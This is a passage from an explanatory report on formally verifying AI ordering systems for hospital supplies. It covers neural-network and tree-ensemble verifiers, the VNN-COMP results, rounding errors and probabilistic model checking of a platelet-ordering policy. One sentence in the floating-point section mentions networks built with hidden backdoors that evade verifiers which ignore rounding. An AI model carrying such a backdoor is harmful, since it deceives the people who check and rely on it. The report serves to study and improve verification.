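*q* ≤ (*t* − *s*) + 0.5 × *s*/2 = *t* − 0.75*s* ≤ 70.

This technique, called linear relaxation, works here because the line still contains *s*, which partly cancels the *s* in the first term. A lower limit on the order requires a line that never goes above the ReLU, such as *a*(*s* − 10) with any slope *a* between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives a lower limit of 30 vials, while a slope of 1 gives 35, which is the true minimum. The "α" in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won in both 2025 and 2026, refers to optimising such slopes. The "β" refers to a method for using the information from each split in the bounds.

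The network also passes the other tests. The order falls by 1 vial for each extra vial of stock up to 10, and by half a vial for each one beyond 10, so higher stock never increases it. A 5% error in a count of at most 20 vials is at most 1 vial, so it changes the order by at most 1 vial.

### Exact answers and their cost

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and as complete if it proves every true property. Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete, because it could not prove the limit of 72. In theory, exact encodings are both sound and complete.

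One exact encoding turns the network into an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU that could be either on or off gets a variable *z*, which is 1 or 0. For *y* = ReLU(*s* − 10), the constraints are

*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *s* − 10, *y* ≤ 10*z*, *y* ≤ *s* − 10 + 10(1 − *z*).

If *z* is 1, these constraints force *y* to equal *s* − 10, and if *z* is 0, they force *y* to be zero. A solver that maximises *q* under them returns exactly 70, along with the worst-case input, which is a target of 70 and an empty shelf.

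SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has any solution. Here the question would be whether some *t* and *s* in the region make *q* greater than 72. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how the verifier Marabou handles such questions. It first ignores the ReLU rules and solves the linear programme that remains. If that has no solution, the property is true. If the solution breaks a ReLU rule, Marabou splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case and tries again.

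Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. The small network has only one undecided ReLU, because *t* − *s* is always positive, but a network with 100 can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Good bounds rule out most combinations early, though no known method avoids this exponential growth for every network. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so a fast method for all networks would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe cannot be solved quickly.

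A ReLU network can encode the logic puzzle 3-SAT, which asks for a choice of true or false for each variable that makes every clause in a list true. A clause might be "A or B or not C". Let the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the network also computes *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each input *x*, which is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these outputs zero, so a method that can always determine whether a network has such an input can solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

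This result concerns the hardest networks, and many others are much easier to verify. The annual competition VNN-COMP even includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them in 2026.

### Random forests and boosted trees

Many demand forecasts, including those in Sierra Leone's allocation system, come from decision trees rather than neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the stock is below 10 vials, and returns a fixed number, the leaf value, at the end of each path. A collection of trees therefore divides the possible inputs into boxes and gives the same output for every input in a box.

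The quickest upper bound adds the largest leaf value from each tree, but it can be too high for the same reason as interval arithmetic. Suppose one tree returns 50 vials if stock is below 10 and 30 otherwise, while another returns 0 below 10 and 15 otherwise. The quick bound is 65, but the largest possible order is 50 because no stock level reaches both large leaves. An exact verifier searches for combinations of leaves that a single input can reach. Each combination corresponds to a box of input values, and the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble, according to *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025).

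A random forest averages its trees, so its output cannot exceed the largest leaf value. In a standard forest, each leaf value is an average of past outcomes, so the forecast cannot exceed the highest demand in the training data. This gives the pharmacist an upper limit on the forecast without any extra work, but it also means the forest will underestimate demand in any outbreak that pushes demand above that limit.

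Boosted trees add up many small corrections, and their output range is harder to bound than that of random forests. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), random forests passed a check on their output range within fractions of a second. Boosted trees took from 2 seconds, for 20 trees of depth 5, to almost two and a half hours, for 25 trees of depth 15. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) tested a different property, whether small input changes alter a classification, and boosted trees seemed easier to verify than forests. Verification times in that study ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds and grew exponentially with model size.

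Verifiers nevertheless handle many models of practical size. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) covered models with hundreds of trees, and a more recent tool handles up to 800. Developers can also make verification easier by restricting the model during training. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes a restricted form of boosted trees that can be checked efficiently and still matches the best accuracy on public datasets.

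A single counterexample does not show how widespread a problem is. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg et al., 2026) estimates how many boxes in the input space contain an input whose output changes too much when certain features change. Naik, Garg and colleagues tested their tool on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. The estimate has a proven margin of error, but it counts every box equally, regardless of how often real cases fall in it.

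*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) shows that an accurate model with only four inputs can still violate basic engineering rules. The model used 100 boosted trees of depth 5 to predict whether the ground at a site would spread sideways in an earthquake, and it was right for 82.5% of test sites. Kumar specified four rules based on engineering knowledge, including that stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. An SMT solver found a counterexample to each within a second. One rule covered sites with weak shaking that were far from any riverbank or other free face. Only four of the 7,291 sites in the dataset fit that description, and none of them had spread, but the model predicted spreading for some combinations of inputs that did fit it.

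An ordering model could easily have the same weakness. Weeks when stock is critically low and a delivery is late are rare in the records, but the order matters most in those weeks.

Kumar then retrained the model with a setting that forces the predicted risk to rise with shaking. The solver took 480 seconds to prove that the new model satisfied this rule by comparing two copies of the whole model, but only 0.6 seconds by checking each tree separately. The faster method works because if no tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum cannot fall either. A pharmacist could use it to prove that higher stock never increases an order. If one tree fails the check, however, the full model may still satisfy the rule, and only the slower method can determine whether it does.

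The retrained model was right for 69.3% of test sites and still broke the other three rules. None of the 33 models that Kumar trained both exceeded 80% accuracy and satisfied all four rules. Retraining may reduce accuracy less for an ordering model, because the correct order size does fall as stock rises, but developers would have to measure the loss.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives every verifier the same networks, questions and time limits on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 competition ranked seven tools and had 16 benchmarks in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools and had 24 benchmarks in its main track, with 467 networks and 3,373 questions.

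α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in about two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT and NeuralSAT each answered just under 80%. A deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which searches briefly for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation without any splitting, answered 46%.

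The results varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the networks do | Inputs | Questions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Collins RUL | Estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| NN4Sys | Make predictions for databases and video streaming | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 184 |
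| ML4ACOPF | Plan the output of power stations | 22–402 | 69 | 68 | 66 |
| TinyImageNet | Classify photographs | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| ViT | Classify photographs with a transformer | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 |

None of the benchmarks is a network for ordering supplies, but some are similar. The Collins networks predict one number from a series of past measurements, much like a demand forecast. The questions about them include whether the estimate moves in the right direction when a measurement rises, and whether it stays stable when several measurements are off by 5% to 40%. Seven tools answered all 62 questions, but most of these cover only inputs close to one recorded case, which is easier than covering every possible case.

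The ML4ACOPF networks resemble an allocation system. They predict the solution of an optimisation problem, and the verifier checks whether the predicted plan could break the power grid's physical limits by more than a set tolerance. A hospital group could similarly check whether a network could ever allocate more stock than is available.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers in the ViT benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters, while some NN4Sys networks have millions. But a transformer multiplies its internal values together, which is harder to bound than a ReLU, and each ViT verification query allows all 3,072 inputs to vary at once.

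ACAS Xu is probably the best guide to how long it would take to verify a small ordering network. Each of its 45 networks has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and many of the verification problems cover large regions of possible flight situations. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every one within a limit of about two minutes, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. If a hospital had a separate network of this size for each of 2,000 product lines, and each of the four requirements took two seconds to check, checking them all would take about four and a half hours, so the hospital could repeat the checks after every retraining.

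### Training a network to be provable

Ordinary training rewards a network for correct answers on its examples. Certified training also computes bounds on the output over a small region around each example, and penalises the network if the bounds allow a wrong answer anywhere in that region. Networks trained this way tend to have bounds tight enough for a proof, but lose some accuracy.

Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 2. One certified network classified 83.54% of the unaltered test photographs correctly. For 66.04%, α,β-CROWN also proved that no allowed change would cause a wrong answer. For another 6.58%, it found neither a proof nor a counterexample within 1,000 seconds.

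A wider network was correct more often, at 85.37%, but only 60.28% of its answers came with a proof, and 14.33% of the checks timed out. If the property held in every check that timed out, the wider network would be more robust than the narrower one, at 74.6% against 72.6%. Nobody can tell whether it did, so a buyer who insists on proof would have to choose the narrower network. Across six such networks, about 5% of checks (2,994 of 60,000) timed out.

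Time-outs should be much rarer for a small network with tabular inputs, such as stock, recent demand and days since the last delivery. With five inputs, a verifier can divide each into ten ranges and check all 100,000 resulting boxes. For a photograph with 3,072 inputs, dividing each into just two ranges would produce 2^3,072 boxes, which is too many to check.

The loss of accuracy may be smaller too. The correct order changes gradually as stock falls, whereas the correct label of a photograph can change abruptly from "cat" to "dog", so requiring the order to change only slightly when stock does rules out few good networks. A small loss can't be assumed, however, because obeying the rules still reduced the accuracy of Kumar's four-input model considerably, even though verification was quick.

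### When "proved" is wrong

Some verdicts in the competition were not proofs. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes and reports that a property is true if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers still credited it with 204 of them in the main track, because a tool loses points for such a verdict only if another tool presents a valid counterexample. NNV and n2v include conformal prediction methods for large networks, and these methods give only probabilistic guarantees. A hospital that buys a "verified" network should ask which method produced the verdict.

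Sound methods can also have faulty implementations. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, one from α,β-CROWN, and none from Vibecheck or PyRAT. On the ViT benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. Those extra proofs may be right, but the benchmark's designers had removed most questions with a known counterexample, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

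Even a verifier without bugs usually proves a statement about exact real numbers, but the hospital's computer rounds its numbers. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0, because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly and drops the 1. A network that added 2⁵³ to an order of one vial and then subtracted it would therefore order no vials. Doing the subtraction before the addition gives the right answer, so the result can depend on how the software arranges its sums. Cordeiro and colleagues list several things that can change this arrangement, including graphics processors that add numbers in parallel and software that merges layers to save time.

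Rounding can also break the rule that higher stock never increases an order. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign's output never falls as its input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does.

In an honestly trained ordering network, rounding errors are usually tiny compared with a vial, and the pharmacist can allow for them by proving a limit of 71.9 vials instead of 72. This margin does not protect against sabotage. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who built networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

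One remedy is to verify the code that actually runs, but existing software verifiers scale poorly to neural network code. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same gap for proofs that small input changes have small effects. Another remedy is to convert the network to whole-number arithmetic, where the sequence of additions does not affect the result, and verify that version. This seems practical for a small ordering network.

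Errors can also arise in converting vials to the network's inputs. Developers usually rescale inputs, such as by dividing stock by 100. If the requirement given to the verifier uses a different scale from the ordering software, the proof covers the wrong range of stock. Yes-or-no inputs cause a milder problem, because a verifier may treat "public holiday" as any number from 0 to 1 and report a counterexample at 0.4, which no real day can produce. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap and point to Vehicle, a specification language in which developers state the requirement in the original units and a compiler translates it.

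### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by feeding it to the network and looking at the order. Confirming that no counterexample exists is harder. One approach is to test verifiers on questions with known answers, such as the networks built from 3-SAT puzzles, where 50 of the puzzles have a solution and 50 do not. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains networks trained to have counterexamples that ordinary searches miss. As with tests of an ordering system, a good record on these benchmarks cannot show that the next verdict is right.

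A better approach is for the verifier to write down its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Isac and colleagues added this to Marabou. For the small ordering network, the proof that no order exceeds 72 vials has two cases:

1. If *s* is at most 10, then *q* = *t* − *s*. Adding the known limits *t* ≤ 70 and −*s* ≤ 0 gives *q* ≤ 70.
2. If *s* is at least 10, then *q* = *t* − 0.5*s* − 5. Adding *t* ≤ 70 to half of −*s* ≤ −10 gives *q* ≤ 60.

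The checker needs only the list of cases and the multipliers for each limit, which are 1 and 1 in the first case and 1 and 0.5 in the second. It confirms that the cases cover every stock level and that, in each case, the weighted sum of the limits contradicts an order above 72. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Like the prices that certified an allocation, the multipliers can come from any source, because wrong ones don't produce a contradiction.

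A larger network may need millions of cases, but recording them takes little extra time. On the ACAS Xu networks, producing proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average and almost always succeeded. Checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it.

The checker must also be trustworthy. Marabou's original checker uses rounded arithmetic, so it could share some of the verifier's errors. Researchers have since written another in Imandra, a language that supports exact arithmetic and formal proofs about programs. It is slower, but that should matter little to a hospital that checks a network once per retraining. Most verifiers do not yet produce proofs that can be checked this way, and the organisers of VNN-COMP describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it applies to the network as described in the file, not to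 the rounded arithmetic that the ordering software uses to run it.

### A proved limit and a bad order

The small network never orders more than 70 vials, but its orders can still overflow a store that holds 72. With 20 vials on the shelf and a target of 70, it orders 55, which brings the stock to 75. The pharmacist proved a limit on the order, but preventing overflow requires a limit on the order plus the stock already there. A verifier would find this counterexample immediately if someone asked it to check that this total never exceeds 72.

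The network also meets all four requirements if the forecasting model sets the target at 50 every week. Whenever 10 vials or fewer remain, the order brings the stock back to exactly 50, but the wards need more than 50 in 16% of weeks. To rule this out, the specification would have to relate the target to demand, and a proof about the network's output contains no information about demand.

The proof also doesn't guarantee that the inputs are correct. If the computer shows 20 vials but the shelf is empty because the vials have expired, a target of 50 leads to an order of 35. That order is within every proved limit, but it would leave the wards short in about 69% of weeks. The requirement about miscounted stock covered only errors of 5%, which are much smaller than this one.

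Verification works best for ruling out absurd orders, such as ordering nothing for an empty shelf or a year's supply after a small change in the stock count. Showing that a series of reasonable orders keeps patients supplied requires checking the ordering policy over many weeks, because the outcome also depends on demand and deliveries between orders.

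## Checking an ordering policy over weeks and months

An ordering policy can pass every test on single orders and still let the stock run down over several weeks. Suppose a wholesaler limits a pharmacy to 45 vials a week, and the wards use 40 a week on average. The pharmacy starts with 64 vials, and the wards use 52 in each of the first three weeks. They use at least that many in about one week in nine. The pharmacist orders the full 45 each week, but the stock still falls to 57 at the start of the second week and 50 at the start of the third, which leaves patients two vials short.

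Probabilistic model checking follows the stock from day to day, which the bounds on single orders do not. A program works through every state the stock can reach, using the probability of each possible demand, and calculates how likely a specified event is.

### States, orders and probabilities

The starting point is a Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a set of states with an initial state, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition function *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which gives the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ after action *a*. For the pharmacy, a state might be the number of vials on the shelf, and an action might be the size of the order.

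The next state can depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything that affects what happens next. That includes the vials on order if the lead time is two weeks, and the age of every unit if the product expires quickly.

A policy π picks one action in each state, so the model becomes a Markov chain with transition probabilities *P*(*s*, π(*s*), *s*′). If the policy is a neural network, the checker runs the network once for each reachable state and records the order. It does not analyse the network's weights, so this step works for networks far too large for methods that bound a network's output.

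The checker then computes the probability of an event within a time limit, such as the store becoming empty within 100 days. In PRISM and Storm, two widely used model checkers, this query is P=? [F<=100 "empty"], where F stands for "finally".

### A store with three states

In this example, a store's stock is adequate, low or empty. Adequate stock stays adequate the next day with probability 0.95 and otherwise turns low. Low stock returns to adequate with probability 0.90, stays low with probability 0.09 and runs out with probability 0.01.

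Let *a*ₙ be the probability that the store empties within *n* days if stock is adequate now, and *l*ₙ the same probability if stock is low. Both are zero for *n* = 0. One more day gives

*a*ₙ₊₁ = 0.95*a*ₙ + 0.05*l*ₙ

*l*ₙ₊₁ = 0.90*a*ₙ + 0.09*l*ₙ + 0.01.

Repeating this calculation gives the risk over any period:

| Days | Risk if stock is adequate now | Risk if stock is low now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00% |
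| 2 | 0.05% | 1.09% |
| 10 | 0.47% | 1.50% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 365 | 17.3% | 18.1% |

A quick estimate confirms the risk of about 5% over 100 days. The store is low on about 5.2% of days and empties after 1% of those, so the chance of it emptying is about 0.052% a day, or once in about 1,900 days.

### A neural network that orders platelets

In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied this method to a policy for ordering blood platelets, which expire within five days. The model is based on a regional blood bank in the north-east Netherlands, whose ordering problem Haijema, van der Wal and van Dijk had studied in *Blood Platelet Production*. Hospitals there needed about 144 pools of platelets a week, and each unit in the model stands for four pools.

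A state records the day of the week, the number of units at each of five ages, and the order on its way. The store holds up to 30 units. The policy can order only from Monday to Friday, in any amount that would fit alongside the current stock, and the order arrives the next morning. Average demand ranges from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays.

The policy is a neural network with three layers of 256 units. Gross trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward fell by 5 points for each unit of unmet demand and by 1 point for each expired unit. After 25,000 simulated runs, the best average reward was −47.13. If this is the total for a run, it could mean about 47 expired units and no unmet demand, or about nine units of unmet demand and no expired units.

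The COOL-MC tool followed the network's orders from the initial state and found 5,209 reachable states, compared with 1,684,220 in the full model. Storm then calculated a 2.9% probability of an empty store within 200 steps. Each day takes two steps, one for the order and one for the demand, so this is the risk over 100 days. At the same rate, the risk over a year would be about 10%.

Model checking on the full model produced an optimal policy with about a 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ risk of an empty store, or 3 in 10 billion. The network also had to limit waste, which may account for part of the difference. But developers could not have told from the training reward that so much less risk was possible. When they find such a difference, they can retrain the network, block some of its orders or use the calculated policy directly. According to the survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), researchers increasingly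 use the method to produce policies as well as to check them.

Comparing the network with a simple rule would also be useful. *Blood platelet production with breaks* describes nearly optimal order-up-to rules for a Dutch regional blood bank. These rules cut shortages from 1% to 0.1% and waste from 20% to 1%. Running the same query on such a rule would show whether the network is any safer.

Gross also asked how often the store empties without warning. The probability that stock stays at 5 units or more until the step when it runs out is 1.5%, about half of the total risk. The true share of sudden failures may be higher, because a run counts as having a warning if stock dipped below 5 at any earlier time, even months before. A warning level of 5 is also low for a Sunday, when demand is 5 units or more about 23% of the time. A level that varied with the day of the week would give staff more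 notice.

The checker can repeat its calculation after any change to the network. When Gross removed the network's information about the freshest stock, the risk of an empty store rose more than tenfold, to about 33%. A blood bank could use this kind of test to learn which of its stock counts most need to be accurate.

### What "empty" misses

The model counts the store as empty when its total stock is zero, but it subtracts demand and adds the pending order in the same step. Suppose Monday starts with 5 units, the policy orders 14 and patients need 8. Three units of demand, or 12 pools, go unmet. The model moves to Tuesday morning with 14 units in stock, so it never records an empty store.

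A store can therefore count as empty only after a Saturday, a Sunday or a weekday on which the policy ordered nothing. A store that is empty on Monday morning has nothing for that day's patients, who need 26 pools on average, because Monday's order arrives on Tuesday. But the 2.9% leaves out every day on which stock ran short while an order was on its way, so the probability of at least one day with unmet demand could be much higher.

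An extreme policy shows how many shortages the query can miss. Suppose the blood bank orders one unit each day from Monday to Thursday, and on Friday orders as much as the store can hold. The single units keep the store from counting as empty on a weekday. After the first week, every weekend starts with at least 26 units, while weekend demand averages 5, so the chance of emptying the store is about 3 in 100 billion per weekend. But Friday's order expires on Wednesday night, so the store starts Thursday with at most 3 units when patients need 5 on average, and Friday with at most 4 when they need 6.5. This policy would leave patients short on most Thursdays and Fridays, yet its calculated risk of an empty store over 14 weeks would be below one in a billion. The study's optimal policy may be far better than this, but we can't tell from its score on this query.

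Gross also replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. This changed the policy in 11.8% of the reachable states but barely changed the risk of an empty store. Gross concludes that the network places these orders when stock is already ample. The gap described above may also explain the result, because any order at all prevents the store from counting as empty the next morning.

The problem can be fixed by adding one yes-or-no variable to the model that switches on when demand exceeds the stock available that day, and writing the query in terms of that variable. This at most doubles the number of states. A complete specification would also distinguish between patients. Gross's model lets any unit serve any patient, whereas Haijema and colleagues separate demand for young platelets, for cancer and blood diseases, from demand for platelets of any age.

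Unmet demand does not always leave a patient untreated, because hospitals can often buy platelets urgently. The hospital in *Reduction of Platelet Outdating and Shortage by Forecasting Demand* bought 2,988 units in emergency purchases over about ten years, during which it transfused 46,205 units. The same calculated shortage would do more harm if it involved a drug that nobody nearby could supply.

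### How far to trust three in ten billion

The study assumes that daily demand follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for the number of independent events that occur at a fixed average rate. It also caps demand at 20 units a day. Without the cap, Wednesday demand would exceed 20 about once in 200 years. Gross notes that the cap slightly distorts the tail of the distribution. That hardly affects a risk of 2.9%, but it matters for a risk of 3 in 10 billion, because events that rare depend entirely on the tail.

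Platelet demand varies more than a Poisson distribution allows, because one patient can need several units. *Platelet Inventory Management with Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2023) tested two years of data from one hospital, separately for Mondays and Sundays, and rejected the Poisson distribution. A negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation, fitted well. *2-Approximation Algorithms for Perishable Inventory Control* (2016) uses a compound Poisson distribution, in which both the number of patients and the units per patient vary, for a hospital where most platelets go to heart surgery.

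Gross's model partly allows for this, because its demand arrives in lumps of four pools. Monday's demand averages 26 pools with a standard deviation of about 10, twice what a Poisson count of single pools would give. The ordinary variation in the model may therefore be about right.

Rare surges are the bigger problem. Suppose an accident or outbreak triples weekend demand once in 1,000 weekends, or about once in 19 years. Even a store that starts the weekend with 26 units would then have a 0.6% chance of running out. Averaged over all weekends, this adds about 6 in a million to the risk, 200,000 times the 3 in 100 billion that the model gives for such a store. A few years of records cannot rule out such surges. The figure of 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ is therefore correct for the model, but it is almost no guide to how often a real blood bank would run out.

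### Two robots and ten minutes

Model checkers can also analyse deliveries within a hospital. *QANAD* (Ye, Yan and Gerasimou, 2024) models an urgent delivery of medicine to a hospital room, which must arrive within ten minutes with 99.9% probability. A robot with an arm loads the same medicine onto two mobile robots, which take different routes. The shorter route passes through a pair of doors that may both be closed, and the longer one is often crowded. Judging by past deliveries, neither route alone is reliable enough.

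The model has 126 states. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.999 that at least one robot delivers in time, 0.178 that both do, and 3.61 × 10⁻⁵ that both get stuck. Each query took a few hundredths of a second. The 0.999 is published to only three decimals, so the exact result could be just above or just below the target.

Without the time limit, the checker also gave the result as a formula. If the robots complete their routes with probabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability of a delivery is

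0.9998 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₂),

where 0.9998 is the assumed probability that loading succeeds. Two routes that each work 97.2% of the time are enough to reach 99.9%. The formula assumes that the routes fail independently. If a power cut or a network failure stopped both robots on one mission in 1,000, no improvement to the individual routes could meet the target.

The inputs come from expert judgement and past deliveries, and the researchers analysed a model of the mission rather than testing the mission with real robots. Other work on delivery robots uses "verification" in a weaker sense. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) reports that a simulation passed 48 checks, such as whether the completed and incomplete requests add up to the number created. These checks confirm the simulation's bookkeeping, but the paper says they do not establish validity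 for a particular hospital.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

Robust Markov decision processes replace each exact probability with a set of possible values, and the checker calculates the result for the worst values in the set. In the interval version, each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit.

Suppose the planner of the three-state store knows only that adequate stock turns low with a probability between 3% and 7%. Low stock recovers with a probability between 80% and 95%, stays low with 5% to 15%, and empties with 0.5% to 2%. Suilen and colleagues describe how to find the worst case:

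1. Give each outcome its lower limit. For low stock these are 80%, 5% and 0.5%, which leaves 14.5% to distribute.
2. Raise the worst outcome to its upper limit. Emptying rises to 2%, which leaves 13%.
3. Do the same for the next worst. Staying low rises to 15%, which leaves 3%.
4. Give the rest to the best outcome, so recovery gets 83%.

Repeating this for every state and day gives a worst-case risk of 14.0% over 100 days. Reversing the order gives a best-case risk of 1.5%. The original 5% lies between them.

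Narrow intervals need a lot of data. Suppose the records contain 100 days with low stock, and the store emptied after one of them. The 95% confidence interval for the probability that the store empties after a low-stock day runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. Even if the planner knew how often adequate stock turns low and how often low stock stays low, the risk of the store emptying within 100 days could be from 0.1% to 24%. Since the store is low on only 5.2% of days, collecting 100 low-stock days would take more than five years.

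The worst case can also be too pessimistic, because the step-by-step method sets each probability to its worst value separately. In reality, a single cause, such as higher average demand, changes many of them together. If the planner includes such links, even evaluating one policy becomes NP-hard in general. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) recommends a compromise for inventory, in which the worst-case demand may depend on the current stock but not on the order just placed, since placing an order does not cause patients to fall ill.

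A simpler option for a hospital that has already chosen its policy is to write a separate model for each of a few scenarios, such as a normal year, an outbreak and a late supplier, and run the ordinary checker on each. The highest result is a valid upper limit if one of the scenarios is right.

The planner has to add events that the model leaves out, such as a day with demand above 20 units in Gross's model, because widening the intervals does not add them.

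Planners can also account for uncertainty when choosing orders. *Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control* (2026) assumes that the buyer knows only the expected demand, which is updated as new information arrives. It proves that an order-up-to policy is still optimal in this model. In its experiments, the approach did particularly well with highly variable demand and few past records, but its advantage depended on how reliable the expected demand was.

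### Simulation when there are too many states

Platelets suit model checking because they expire quickly. There are 324,632 ways to distribute up to 30 units over five ages. For a drug with a two-year shelf life and ages counted in weeks, there are about 10³⁰. A fixed policy reaches only some of these states, but probably still far too many to list.

Statistical model checking simulates the policy many times and counts how often the event occurs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, give the standard formula for the number of runs:

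*k* ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²),

where ε is the acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of a larger one. An estimate within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, however many states the model has. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, needs at most 9,701 for the same precision. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this interval always lies inside the one from the standard formula, so planners lose nothing by using it.

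A few thousand simulation runs are enough to detect a risk like the network's 2.9%, but simulation is impractical for very small risks. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take almost ten billion runs without a single empty store. An exact checker can verify a risk that small without simulation, provided that the model is small enough.

Some tools also overstate the confidence of their results. Budde and colleagues found ten that let users set the precision of an estimated probability in advance, and only two of these used a method with a proven guarantee. Many of the others keep simulating until the confidence interval looks narrow enough, so they stop too early when the first runs happen to agree.

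Average costs are even harder to estimate if rare events dominate them. Budde and colleagues simulated a process in which about one run in 1,000 has a very high value. With 500 runs, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because most sets of 500 runs include no such run. The cost of shortages could easily have this pattern. The researchers recommend methods that use a known upper limit on the cost of any one run. A hospital can calculate this limit if it simulates a fixed number of days.

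### Bounding the risk without listing the states

Supermartingale certificates give a proof instead of an estimate, and they also work when the state is continuous, such as the temperature of a shipment. A certificate is a function *V* that gives every state a danger score. The score must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every bad state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a bad state is then at most the score of the starting state. For example, if the system had a 10% chance of reaching a score of 1, its average future score would be at least 0.1, so it must have started at 0.1 or higher. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) builds on this theorem.

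For the three-state store, the score can depend on the number of days left, *n*:

- adequate stock: 0.000521*n*
- low stock: 0.000521*n* + 0.01042
- empty store: 1

When stock is adequate, having one fewer day left tomorrow lowers the score by 0.000521. Stock also has a 5% chance of turning low, which would add 0.01042, or 0.000521 on average. The two changes cancel out, so the score does not rise on average. A similar calculation works for low stock. With 100 days left, the score for adequate stock is 0.0521, which proves that the risk is at most 5.21%. The exact figure is 5.03%. A checker can confirm the certificate with two short calculations that cover every value of *n*, without working through the 100 days.

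For a larger system, a computer has to search for the function. One approach fixes its general form, such as a polynomial, and uses a solver to find coefficients that satisfy the conditions in every state. Another trains a neural network to serve as the function, then verifies that it meets the conditions. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) does this for systems such as a pendulum that a second neural network keeps upright despite random disturbances.

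*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) extends the method to uncertain probabilities, so that one certificate covers a range of parameter values. The test problem was a single number that moves at random between −2 and 150, which a policy can push upwards. The program had to separate the parameter values for which some policy reaches 90 with at least 90% probability from those for which none does. In three versions of the problem, each run with two solvers, classifying 60% of the parameter values took between 46 seconds and three and a half minutes on a machine with 72 virtual processor cores. In one version, neither solver classified 87.5% within 15 minutes.

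That problem has one changing quantity, while Gross's platelet model has eight. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025), which handles more complex requirements, also reports difficulty with even the best solvers. For now, a hospital could use such certificates for a simplified model of a single product, but would have to rely on simulation for a detailed model of its whole stock.

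## Proofs about the whole supply system

A proof about an ordering network or a single store leaves out most of what can go wrong between a factory and a patient. A shipment can warm up on the road, wait days for an assessor or arrive when the cold store is full. A system-level proof covers the AI together with everything it acts on. It needs a world model of the whole chain and a specification of acceptable outcomes. A verifier then produces or checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

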